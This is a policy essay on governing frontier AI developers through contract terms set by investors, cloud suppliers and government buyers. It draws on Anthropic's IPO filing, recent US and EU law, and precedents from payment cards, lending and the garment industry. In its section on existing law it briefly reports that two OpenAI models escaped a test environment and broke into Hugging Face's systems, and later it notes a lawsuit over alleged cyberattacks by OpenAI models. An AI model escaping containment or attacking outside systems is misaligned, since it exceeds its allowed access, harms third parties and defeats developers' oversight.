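# Governing frontier AI through investment, supply and procurement contracts

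## Who funds, supplies and buys from frontier AI developers

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Google and Meta do this inside much larger businesses. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, do little else, and neither could fund its operations alone. They raise capital from investors and lenders, rent most of their computing power from other companies, and sell to businesses, private individuals and governments. A contract governs each of these relationships and can include conditions, which are terms that make money, computing power or purchases depend on what the recipient does. Regulation by contract means setting an industry's rules through such terms, one agreement at a time, instead of through statutes or regulations. How far this could work for frontier AI depends on who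 pays whom and how badly each side needs the deal.

### The money that passes through one developer

US securities law requires a company to publish its finances before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October ahead of its stock-market listing, is therefore an unusually full public record of how a frontier developer finances its operations. Part-year figures in such filings are usually unaudited, and most readers know Anthropic's through press accounts of the filing and of an amended version dated 2 November.

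Frontier AI developers raise some of their money by selling shares. Amazon had invested about $18 billion in Anthropic by the time the company filed for its IPO, and has promised up to $15 billion more if certain conditions are met. Google has invested about $23 billion so far and will add $20 billion if Anthropic meets performance targets, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, which relays Bloomberg's reading of the filing. The November listing raised a further $81.3 billion. Alongside it, six chip and cloud companies (AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC) bought $26 billion of shares privately, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

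Debt is the other source, and Anthropic borrows some of it directly. At the end of June it owed Amazon $6.2 billion in convertible notes, which are loans the lender can swap for shares, and it had a $15 billion credit line from banks led by Morgan Stanley. It can also draw up to $77 billion more in convertible notes from Amazon, Google and the chipmaker Broadcom. In other deals, a company set up for the purpose borrows money to buy chips and rents them to Anthropic, while Broadcom backstops the loan. Hindustan Times lists two such deals, of $35 billion and $63 billion.

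Anthropic spends most of its money on compute, meaning specialised chips, the data centres that house them, and electricity. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports revenue of $33.24 billion for the first nine months of 2026 and a rise in compute and infrastructure costs of $14.4 billion, or 329%, over the same period of 2025. The increase implies total compute and infrastructure costs of roughly $18.8 billion, or about 57 cents per dollar of revenue. The company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

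Anthropic has promised much larger sums for later years. At the end of September it had committed about $895.4 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for compute, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments. Other published totals are lower because they use different dates and definitions. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* compares a Reuters figure of at least $518 billion, from an earlier confidential prospectus, with a MarketWatch estimate of $807 billion that includes both fixed commitments and spending that may never happen. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) totals seven of the contracts at $630 billion and reports that 70% of that sum is non-cancellable, so Anthropic owes that portion whether or not it uses the capacity.

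Such long commitments probably make it harder to add conditions later. A supplier that wants a new safety term in an agreement running to 2036 must either persuade the developer to renegotiate or wait until it expires.

Several companies invest in frontier AI developers, lend to them and supply them, and three of these companies also sell the developers' models. The supply figures below come from Hindustan Times' reporting on the documents, and those for the amended filing come from its article *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*.

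| Company | Puts in equity | Lends | Supplies (Anthropic's commitment) | Resells Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $18bn, up to $15bn more | $6.2bn of notes outstanding, more available | About $110bn, through 2036 | Yes |
| Google (Alphabet) | About $23bn, $20bn more on targets | Notes available | About $121bn | Yes |
| Microsoft | Joined the $26bn private sale | None reported | $44.9bn | Yes |
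| Broadcom | Joined the $26bn private sale | Notes available; backstops chip loans | About $161bn, equipment leases | No |
| SpaceX | None reported | None reported | Up to $120.5bn | No |

Amazon, Google and Microsoft are hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centres and rent out computing power. All three also build or sell models that compete with Anthropic's Claude. In the filing, Anthropic describes them as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors".

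Anthropic's revenue comes mainly from businesses, which pay according to how much they use the models. More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that the five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that none accounted for more than 10%. But 48% of first-half revenue came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which bill the customer, keep a fee and pass on the rest. One buyer, even a large government department, could therefore probably withdraw without threatening the company's survival. If one of these cloud companies stopped reselling Claude, Anthropic would lose a sales channel, and that company might also be a supplier and a shareholder. Anthropic nevertheless lists its relationship with the US government among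 its risks, following a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models.

OpenAI's accounts are private, and most figures about its finances come from anonymous sources. Its funding is better documented. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment in February, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and the Japanese group SoftBank. Amazon and Nvidia are also its suppliers. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the first part of a new round raised $11 billion in November and included investors from the United Arab Emirates.

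OpenAI's revenue reached US$10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, which relies on one unnamed person for the figure and cautions that OpenAI and Anthropic have calculated revenue differently. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) repeats press reports that OpenAI had a $10.9 billion operating loss that quarter and about 100 million paying ChatGPT customers, so consumers seem to be a larger part of OpenAI's business than of Anthropic's. OpenAI says that governments also build on its platform. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that OpenAI's projected compute spending grew by more than 40% between two investor presentations five months apart. These projections are not directly comparable with Anthropic's signed commitments.

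### How a contract binds

Suppose a bank agrees to lend a developer $2 billion. It pays the first billion at signing and owes the second only after an outside laboratory has tested the developer's next model and reported that it gives no serious help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The favourable report is a condition precedent, meaning something that must be true before a payment or delivery falls due. If the model fails the test, the developer does not receive the second billion, but it has not broken the contract and can still release the model.

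To stop the release, the bank needs a covenant, which is a continuing promise in a financing contract that gives the financier a remedy if it is broken. The developer might promise that, while the loan is outstanding, it will not release any model that has failed the test. If it releases one anyway, the bank may demand early repayment.

An information right entitles the bank to receive specified facts, such as the full test report, or notice of a serious security incident within three days. An audit right lets the bank, or an expert it appoints, inspect records and systems directly instead of relying on what the developer sends. A termination right allows a party to end the contract, either because the other side has broken it or simply by giving notice. Anthropic's contract to rent computing power from SpaceX let either side end it on 90 days' notice, according to InterCapital's *Meet the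 father of Claude*, which draws on SpaceX's prospectus of May 2026.

The hypothetical loan has several weaknesses. The bank can waive the test if it prefers to earn the interest. Once it has paid the second billion, the condition precedent no longer has any effect, and only the covenant still binds the developer. A developer with other lenders can refuse the terms at the outset. Someone harmed by the model is a third party and ordinarily cannot enforce a contract they did not sign.

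The right counterparty can also be unclear. In the chip deals that Broadcom backstops, the borrower is the company that owns the chips, so a safety covenant in the loan would bind a company that trains no models. To bind Anthropic, the lenders would need a matching promise in the lease.

Statutes differ from contracts on each of these points. A legislature makes a statute, usually after public debate, and it binds everyone within its scope, including developers who would never have agreed to it. Regulators, prosecutors and courts enforce it, so enforcement doesn't depend on a bank's commercial interest in the borrower. Changing it takes another vote, whereas two parties to a contract can rewrite their terms without telling anyone. This makes contracts quick to adapt to a new risk, but also quick to weaken. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) treats contracts and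 statutes as successive steps in the oversight of frontier AI. A laboratory first publishes who holds which powers, which it can do alone. A contract then gives an outsider the authority to call a halt, and a law makes the arrangement last.

### The law that already applies

*Nobody is governing AI* (Snow, 2026) described AI rules as "either nonexistent, stalled in committee, or under active attack" almost everywhere. That was an overstatement even in June 2026, when it was made, and legislators have added rules since.

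The European Union's AI Act came into force in 2024. Its chapter on general-purpose AI models, which affects frontier developers most directly, began to apply in August 2025. Providers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The EU has postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI in fields such as recruitment and medicine, and the new starting dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

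In the United States, the states have gone furthest in regulating frontier AI. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act also requires incident reports and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) credit Illinois with the first law requiring annual third-party audits of large AI models, and note that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it.

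Congress has not passed a comparable law. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), a law firm's survey of the federal position at the end of August, describes an executive order of 2 June that invites developers to give the government access to new models before release but expressly disclaims any licensing requirement. A bipartisan bill, still a discussion draft, would require transparency reports and independent verification from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It would also override state laws on frontier AI safety for three years.

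Yet federal officials could take a model off the market. On 12 June the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to require Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own staff, access to its Fable 5 or Mythos 5 models. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply and no way to check its users' nationality in that time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Commerce lifted the controls almost 20 days later, after Anthropic had promised, among other things, to give the government access to future models before release and to report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments. On paper this resembles a bargain between two parties, with terms that bind no other developer, but Commerce could back its demands with criminal penalties.

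Since these laws exist, the case for governing frontier AI by contract has to be that contracts cover matters the laws leave out, or cover them sooner. The law firm Spencer Fane gives an example that affects customers. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Neither the June executive order nor the Commerce Department's settlement with Anthropic requires a developer to tell its customers about such an event. The firm advises companies that buy AI to write contracts that require notice of any escape within a fixed time and a warranty that the model they are paying for has shown no uncontrolled behaviour in testing.

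## The argument that contract conditions can do the work of legislation

A customer that follows Spencer Fane's advice protects itself. The broader argument is that enough contract terms of this kind, written by investors, suppliers and buyers, could regulate frontier AI in place of a statute. This argument combines three separate claims: that oversight will arrive through contracts, that this is better than no oversight, and that it is better than legislation. The lawyer who has written most directly about the subject accepts the first claim but rejects the third.

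### Who makes which claim

In *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, published in June, Tillipman (2026), who runs the government procurement law programme at George Washington University, argued that oversight of frontier models was coming through the terms a company must accept to sell AI to the government. She was writing about the voluntary framework in the executive order of 2 June, under which the government would get access to a powerful new model up to 30 days before other trusted partners. Tillipman expects agencies to favour suppliers that take part, and she describes three ways that preference can become a requirement.

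Part of her evidence is how developers reacted. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed an order that could not compel them. They may have hoped to help write the details and head off a stricter law. But they were also federal suppliers that wanted more government business, and they had recently seen the government order its agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* had made a similar forecast in March, arguing that the Pentagon's requirements for contractors tend to spread beyond military systems.

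The government has since written the framework that the order called for but had not published it by early September, when a coalition of policy advocates used ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to ask the president to release it. This is consistent with Tillipman's forecast, but confirming the forecast would require finding tenders or contracts in which an agency rewards or requires participation.

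Tillipman doesn't welcome what she predicts. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, written in March, Tillipman (2026) called regulation by contract "flexible yet profoundly inadequate", because two parties negotiate the rules without public deliberation and the result binds only them. She wants Congress and the courts to settle questions such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Her two articles are consistent because they address different questions. She thought in March that a supplier's contract mostly could not restrain the government, and in June that the government's contracts could control suppliers.

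Kreps (2024), in *Mapping the Regulatory Landscape for New Technologies*, comes closest to the second claim, that private pressure is better than nothing. She argues that Congress seldom legislates for a new technology, and that this "isn't necessarily a cause for concern", because older statutes often apply and investors, users, journalists and developers also restrain companies. One example is Beacon, a 2007 Facebook feature that told users' friends what they had bought on other websites. Almost 70,000 people signed a petition against it, advertisers withdrew, and within weeks Facebook made the feature opt-in. Facebook later closed Beacon and paid $9.5 million to settle a class action. Kreps presents the episode as regulation without legislators, but the class action depended on the law. Her argument is also about pressure in general, and contract terms are only one form of it.

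Weak private oversight could also be worse than none if it delays a law that would have protected more people. Hadfield and Freedman warn in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that political support for binding rules can fade when an industry regulates itself, though they don't estimate how large this effect is. Contract conditions might have the same effect, but it is probably smaller when an outsider imposes the terms than when companies write their own.

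The third claim, that private arrangements are preferable to statute, has fewer supporters than the literature on "private governance" might suggest. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues against a central government regulator. He thinks that AI companies, or professions whose work AI threatens, could bend it to their interests, and that Congress would probably underfund it. But his alternative also requires a statute, in which a legislature would create a commission to license competing private bodies. These bodies would set safety standards and audit any developer that chose to join. In return, the developer could not be sued for harm that customers caused by misusing its models. Ball was a fellow at Fathom, the organisation that Freedman runs, so his paper and Hadfield and Freedman's essay are not fully independent support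 for licensed private oversight.

In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) go further in praising contracts. They describe contracts as a foundational part of the legal answer to AI safety, and think that people calling for legislation overlook how much of economic life private agreements already govern. But they write about AI agents, software that takes actions on a company's behalf, and the contracts they discuss mostly allocate authority and losses among the companies that deploy them. They also assume that legislation underpins these contracts. Neither they nor Ball argues that a bank's or a cloud company's conditions could replace a law on frontier developers.

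Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, objects to letting a defence secretary and a chief executive settle military AI policy between them. He objects partly on democratic grounds, but he also makes the practical argument that if Anthropic refuses to allow some use of its model, the government can buy another company's, so only legislation produces limits that outlast a change of supplier or president. Developers sometimes say that they want public rules too. In a statement published by Fortune (2026), OpenAI's Chris Lehane said safety frameworks should come "through democratic institutions", although he was welcoming a voluntary order at the time.

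### What separates a condition from its neighbours

The same safety measure can take several legal forms. A developer might say on its website that outside experts test every model before release, sign a loan agreement that requires this testing, or be subject to a law that requires it. In practice, these forms differ in who can enforce the requirement and what the developer loses by ignoring it.

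| Form | Who sets the terms | Who can enforce them | What the developer risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | The parties to a contract | The party providing the money, computing power or sales | Losing what that party provides, or owing it damages |
| Voluntary pledge | The developer | Usually nobody | Its reputation, or a lawsuit if it misled people |
| Industry standard | A body of companies or experts | Nobody, until a contract or law adopts it | Whatever the adopting contract or law provides |
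| Self-regulation | The industry's own organisation | That organisation, against its members | Expulsion or a penalty, if the rules provide for one |
| Licence | A legislature or regulator | The regulator and the courts | Its permission to operate |
| Liability for harm | Legislatures and courts | The people harmed | Damages after the event |

A measure can move from one row to another. Hadfield and Freedman give the example of American fire codes, which a private association writes and state fire marshals adopt into law. They also cite FINRA, a private self-regulatory body that oversees thousands of US brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. AI companies have a looser arrangement in the Frontier Model Forum, a voluntary membership body that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI set up to develop norms for responsible development and support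 research on risk.

A contract condition can work almost like a licence when the party imposing it is very hard to replace. Tillipman makes this point about the federal government, which buys AI, writes the purchasing rules and decides who is eligible to sell to it. But unlike a company that loses its licence, a developer that loses federal business can still sell to everyone else.

Liability differs more sharply, because someone harmed by a model can sue without having signed anything. Ball doubts that liability works well for a technology with so many possible misuses, and he notes that victims receive only about half the money awarded in US tort cases, with the rest going to lawyers and administration. But contract conditions may depend on liability, the kind of public law they are meant to replace, because it gives investors and insurers a reason to care about safety. Hadfield and Freedman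 argue that insurers cannot price AI risk until the law establishes who pays for harm. Similarly, a lender has little financial reason to demand a safety test if the borrower will never pay for failing one.

### Three promises and who could enforce them

On 29 September 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence alongside President Trump. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor should assess it again, and an independent board committee should receive the reports.

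The list is a pledge as signed, but a lender could copy it almost word for word into a loan agreement, where its terms would become covenants. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", while House Speaker Mike Johnson called it voluntary, according to The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Trump also suggested a committee to oversee the industry, without saying whether its decisions would have any force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to companies to "police yourselves".

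No signatory can therefore take another to court for failing to appoint an auditor. The document allows for its measures to become law later, and until then other parties could make them binding through contracts. An agency could require bidders to show the auditor's report, or a cloud company could make the audit a term of supply. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder both attended the White House meeting but did not sign, so two of the largest providers of computing power have not made the pledge or said that they will require it of the developers they supply.

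The promises to admit embedded evaluators are narrower. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies and committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not others followed. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, then pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. An evaluator inside a developer could see far more than one who receives a finished model to test. But the public promises give evaluators no right to enter. They would get that right only by signing an agreement with the developer, and the developer would still control access if it could end the agreement at will.

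The arrangement would be stronger if a third organisation depended on it. For example, a lender could have the right to demand early repayment if the developer removed the evaluators or withheld records from them. Dismissing an inconvenient evaluator could then cost the developer its loan, and the lender, which has its own money at stake, would decide whether to enforce the term.

Anthropic made its pledge to pause without a counterparty, so it could change the pledge without anyone else's agreement. The company had promised to stop developing more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. It removed that commitment in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out how it manages catastrophic risks. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause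 if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

If the same words had been a covenant in a loan, Anthropic would have needed the lender's consent to remove them. The lender might well have agreed, since a pause would also have threatened its repayment. But it could have asked for something in return, such as an independent review before each release.

A government may still be able to act on a broken pledge by showing that the company deceived the public. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after several alleged cyberattacks by the company's models. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and that its public statements about safety were misleading. The court has not yet ruled on either allegation. If the claim about misleading statements succeeds, companies will have more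 reason to keep the promises they advertise. But it would probably do little to hold a company to a pledge it withdraws openly, as Anthropic did, and it might encourage companies to promise less.

### The argument in five premises

In its strongest form, the case for governing frontier AI by contract runs as follows:

1. Developers depend on a few outside providers of money, computing power or sales.
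2. Some of these providers want safer conduct enough to ask for it.
3. Providers can observe whether developers comply.
4. Providers will enforce their conditions even when that costs them money.
5. Developers cannot simply switch to a provider that asks for less.

If all five premises are true, contracts can make developers behave more safely than they otherwise would. The same provider, or a group acting together, must have the bargaining power, want safer conduct, see what the developer does and be willing to act on it. Tillipman's prediction requires less, since a government can govern an industry by contract without asking for safety at all. Those who claim that contracts are preferable to legislation would also have to show that contracts protect people as widely and as legitimately as a law does, which the five premises don't cover.

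A party's leverage depends on how much the other side would lose if that party withdrew, given the other side's alternatives. Anthropic's suppliers seem to have a lot of leverage over it, because it has made long purchase commitments and relies on cloud marketplaces for sales. The government may also have more leverage than its spending alone would give it. According to Axios, Anthropic's lawyer said at a court hearing in March that at least 100 customers had asked to pause or cancel contracts after the Pentagon acted against the company.

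That figure comes from a party seeking the court's help. It also reflects a power that private buyers lack. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which can exclude a company's products from government contracts and subcontracts, and many customers may have feared for their own federal business. The cloud companies are also shareholders and resellers, so they would lose money if Anthropic failed. To measure leverage properly, researchers would need cases in which a provider threatened to withdraw, with a record of what the developer conceded and how long it would have needed to find a replacement.

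Some buyers want developers to act more safely because they fear blame. Tillipman observes that no agency wants to have chosen the model that later causes a major cyber incident, so officials will value a developer's participation in government testing even where no rule requires it. Lenders and insurers may also want safer conduct if they expect to bear part of the cost of an accident.

Yet the Pentagon, one of the most powerful customers, has used its bargaining position to remove restrictions. In January 2026 it told its officials to include "any lawful use" language in contracts for AI services within 180 days. This language lets the buyer use a system for anything the law allows, even if the supplier's own policy forbids it. Defence officials can reply that elected governments, not suppliers, should decide how the military uses its tools. Rozenshtein has some sympathy with this view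 because he wouldn't want the maker of a fighter jet to choose its missions. But a customer with leverage won't necessarily use it to ask for more caution.

Another doubt is that private providers can write strict terms that protect their own interests but ignore harm to third parties. A bank wants repayment, for example, and a cloud company wants its data centres to be secure. The best evidence of whether providers also guard against harm to third parties would be the conditions they have signed. Terms aimed at such harm would be stronger evidence if the provider had given something up to get them, such as a higher return or an earlier launch.

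Most customers cannot test a frontier model properly. According to Tillipman, federal purchasing teams generally lack the expertise, test facilities and classified threat information needed to judge a model's cyber capabilities. A central laboratory could test models for them. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had reported more than 40 assessments by May 2026, some of them of unreleased models, and a contract could refer to CAISI's findings. However, the Wall Street Journal reported in June that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented the executive order. A private lender cannot rely on assessments it has not seen.

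Testing also covers only part of what a developer does. Ball says that companies adjust their models almost weekly, so a good result for one version may not hold for the next. He would prefer oversight of the whole company, including the models it uses internally and its research practices. Contract conditions could also provide this oversight, but only if developers gave providers much more access than pre-release testing requires. Researchers could assess how well outside checks work by looking for breaches that the checks uncovered before the developer reported them, and for serious failures that the checks missed.

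The federal government has shown that it will punish a supplier even when doing so is inconvenient. It ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products while, according to press reports, the military was using Claude in operations in Iran. It also has milder options than cutting a company off. At the Department of Energy, for example, compliance with the administration's "unbiased AI" principles can affect payment as well as eligibility for a contract, and contractors that falsely certify compliance may face claims under the False Claims Act.

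The dispute with Anthropic also suggests that a useful system is hard to give up. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders had come to depend on Claude so heavily that, if Anthropic told the military to stop using it, the administration would use government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready. A customer in that position has little incentive to end a contract over a missed safety test. Investors also have little incentive to enforce a condition, because a shareholder that halts a product launch lowers the value of its own shares.

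Settling the matter would require comparing providers that lost money by enforcing a safety term with those that let a breach pass. The second group will be hard to count because a lender that waives a condition rarely has reason to announce it.

Few companies can supply data centres at the scale a frontier AI developer needs, and much of the computing power Anthropic has promised to buy is non-cancellable, so leaving one supplier for another could mean paying both. Investors are easier to replace than suppliers of computing power. A developer that can sell shares to the public, as Anthropic now can, has less reason to accept one investor's demands.

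Competition also weakens contract conditions. Altman told OpenAI's staff, in remarks Tillipman quotes, that he expected at least one rival, probably xAI, to tell the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want". The Pentagon could then change suppliers. Lenders and cloud companies similarly compete for developers' business, and the one that demands the most testing may lose it.

If a private regulator in Ball's scheme proved negligent, the government could withdraw its licence, and every developer it had certified would lose its protection from lawsuits. Developers would therefore have a reason to avoid the most lenient regulator. But no single bank or cloud company can punish developers for choosing a laxer competitor. Several providers could agree on common terms, though an agreement between competitors raises antitrust questions.

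The most informative cases would be those where a developer refused a safety condition and looked for capital or computing power elsewhere. If it found an equivalent supply within weeks, at a similar price and on looser terms, the original provider had little power to impose the condition. The condition would have been hard to escape if the search took a year or if every other provider required it too.

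## When contract conditions change behaviour: payment cards, garment factories and project finance

A developer that dislikes a lender's safety condition will compare the cost of meeting it with the cost of breaking it or borrowing elsewhere. The lender makes a similar comparison when it discovers a breach. Simple arithmetic can describe both decisions, and the record of private contracts in other industries gives some idea of how well it predicts what companies do. US government purchasing rules on accessibility and cloud security raise the same questions with a public buyer.

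### A test for each side of the contract

A recipient complies with a condition when compliance costs less than the expected penalty. The expected penalty is the chance that the provider catches and penalises a breach, multiplied by what the recipient would then lose. The numbers in the examples that follow are invented. Suppose a safety condition costs a developer $300 million to meet, losing the lender would cost it $5 billion, and a breach has a 10% chance of causing that loss. The expected penalty is $500 million, so the developer complies.

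If rival lenders would replace 80% of the money, losing the original lender costs the developer only $1 billion. The expected penalty falls to $100 million, and breaking the condition becomes cheaper than complying. The recipient complies when C < p × L × (1 − s), where C is the cost of compliance, p the chance of a penalty, L the loss if nobody replaces the provider, and s the share that rivals would replace. With these figures, the developer stops complying once rivals would replace more than 40% of the money.

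A 10% chance of a penalty could mean that the lender discovers half of all breaches and penalises a fifth of those. Perfect inspection would raise the chance to 20%. But if rivals would replace 80% of the money, the expected penalty would still be only $200 million, and the developer would still break the condition. A lender can therefore spend heavily on auditors without changing the borrower's behaviour if the borrower expects it to forgive breaches and can raise money elsewhere.

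A provider enforces a condition when doing so saves it more than it costs. Suppose an investor owns a tenth of a developer worth $200 billion and can delay the developer's next model until engineers fix a fault. The delay would cost the developer $4 billion in value, of which the investor would bear $400 million. The fault has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that destroys the company, so fixing it would save the investor an expected $200 million, or 1% of its $20 billion stake. The investor lets the launch go ahead because this saving is smaller than its share of the cost of delay.

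If the disaster would also cost people outside the company $1 trillion, the delay would save them an expected $10 billion and cost $4 billion. Society should want the delay, but the investor has no financial reason to insist on it. A larger stake wouldn't help, because the investor's losses from the delay and the disaster would grow in the same proportion. But if the disaster would also reduce the value of the investor's other holdings by $30 billion, the investor's expected saving would rise to $500 million and enforcement would pay. A pension fund with shares in most of the economy may therefore have a better reason to enforce than a venture capital firm.

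The political scientist Richard Locke and his co-authors think buyers should improve conduct by solving problems with their suppliers rather than threatening them. They argue that buyers often lack power over suppliers, that audits produce unreliable information, and that deterrence motivates factories poorly. James, Miles and colleagues (2018) summarise this argument in *Regulating factory safety in the Bangladeshi garment industry*. The test already allows for weak buyers and bad audits, which lower the expected penalty. But if Locke is right about motivation, even a large expected penalty would change behaviour less than the test predicts.

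### Environmental terms in ordinary contracts

Companies were writing public-interest conditions into private contracts long before anyone proposed it for AI. Vandenbergh (2007), in *The New Wal-Mart Effect*, argued that this is a form of governance, because the contracts restrain harm to outsiders, which is normally a government's job. He examined 74 large firms in eight retail and industrial sectors and found that 53% imposed environmental requirements on their suppliers. Those firms accounted for more than 78% of the group's sales. He relied largely on the firms' own descriptions of their policies and did not choose the sectors at random.

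Vandenbergh's figures on lending are closer to the AI case. Of 514 credit agreements that companies filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in the last quarter of 2001, 69% had environmental terms. Of those, 88% required the borrower to obey environmental law, but only 15% required it to go beyond the law. He expected lenders to ask for less where regulation is lax, because they then have less to fear from a borrower's violations. Lenders in his sample were mostly adding private enforcement to public rules. A clause that only requires a company to obey the law would achieve little for frontier AI where the law doesn't yet require anything.

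Public pressure can give companies a motive to impose requirements on their suppliers where the law does not. Environmental groups held hundreds of protests before the retailer Home Depot adopted its requirements. Its main competitor, Lowe's, then reportedly needed only two phone calls to do the same. Consumer pressure doesn't explain every case, since seven of the ten largest makers of industrial machinery, which sell little to the public, also imposed requirements.

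Vandenbergh found no systematic study of whether suppliers did what the contracts required, and little sign that the terms reached the suppliers' own suppliers. He still thought private contracting was often preferable to the realistic alternatives, which in his cases were weak regulation in exporting countries or a market with no environmental terms. He saw it as a way to fill gaps in government regulation and doubted that it could replace that regulation on its own. His work supports the claim that contract conditions can be better than nothing, but not that they are better than legislation.

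### Payment cards: strong leverage, weak enforcement

A shop that accepts payment cards signs a contract with an acquiring bank, which processes the payments on behalf of card brands such as Mastercard and American Express. The shop must also follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), a set of rules for protecting card details. A council created by the card companies maintains the standard. The law firm Manatt's guide *PCI DSS and Card Brands* explains that although governments don't regulate these requirements, a business that ignores them can face penalties from the card brands or lose the ability to take cards.

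Compliance has been much lower than the test would seem to predict, given that few retailers could survive that loss. Park and Hastings (2025), in *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS*, report from Verizon's figures that full compliance fell from 43.4% of organisations in 2020 to 32.4% in 2022 and 14.3% in 2023. They treat the last drop as temporary, because companies were preparing for a new version of the standard. Missing a single requirement rules out full compliance, so many of the organisations that fell short may have met most of the requirements.

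Merchants expect small penalties. The council publishes no schedule of fines, but industry sources put them at $5,000 to $100,000 a month. A large retailer could pay even the top rate, $1.2 million a year, more easily than it could rebuild its computer systems. The acquiring bank, which does most of the monitoring on the card networks' behalf, also earns money from the retailer. Although the retailer can hardly replace the card networks, it may move to another bank if its current one is strict.

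Park and Hastings also compare PCI DSS with three public laws and conclude that compliance is higher where enforcement is stronger. Their method cannot support this. They had no compliance rates for the US health-privacy law HIPAA or the EU's data-protection regulation, so they estimated them from the number of fines. Fewer fines produced a higher score, so a law would score 100% if its regulator never fined anyone. For the EU's cybersecurity directive NIS2, they used a projection of how many member states would write it into national law, which does not measure whether companies comply.

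It is also unclear how much the standard improves security. Vijayan (2015) reported preliminary Verizon results in which no breached company had been fully compliant at the time. But if most companies fail to comply fully, most breached companies will be non-compliant whether or not the rules work. The council made the question harder to settle by arguing that any company that suffers a breach cannot have been fully compliant. eWeek's *PCI-DSS Compliance Helps Prevent Data Breaches Despite IT Doubts* (2011) covered a survey in which 64% of compliant organisations said they had suffered no breach of card data in two years, though better-run companies might both comply more and suffer fewer breaches. Network Computing's *PCI And The Circle Of Blame* concluded from its own investigation that merchants could pass as compliant without making their data any safer.

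### Garment factories: a contract that bound the buyers

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed, killing 1,129 people and injuring about 2,500. Clothing brands had included safety in their codes of conduct for years. After the collapse, under pressure from unions and campaigners, many signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety, a five-year, legally binding agreement with two global union federations. According to James and colleagues, more than 200 companies joined, and the Accord covered about 1,800 factories with 2 million workers, half the country's garment workforce.

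Each brand promised to require inspections of its suppliers, let the results be published, pay prices that let factories afford the repairs, and stop buying from any factory that refused to cooperate. A committee with equal numbers of union and company representatives, chaired by the International Labour Organization, ran the programme. Either side could take a dispute to this committee and then to binding arbitration, and courts in a brand's home country could enforce the award.

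These terms changed what a brand risked by ignoring a dangerous supplier. Under an ordinary code of conduct, a brand that overlooks cracked walls keeps its cheap shirts and usually pays nothing unless the building falls. Under the Accord, the brand would be breaking a contract, and the unions could bring a claim. The unions had signed the Accord but did not buy or sell shirts, so they lost nothing when a brand had to give up a cheap supplier.

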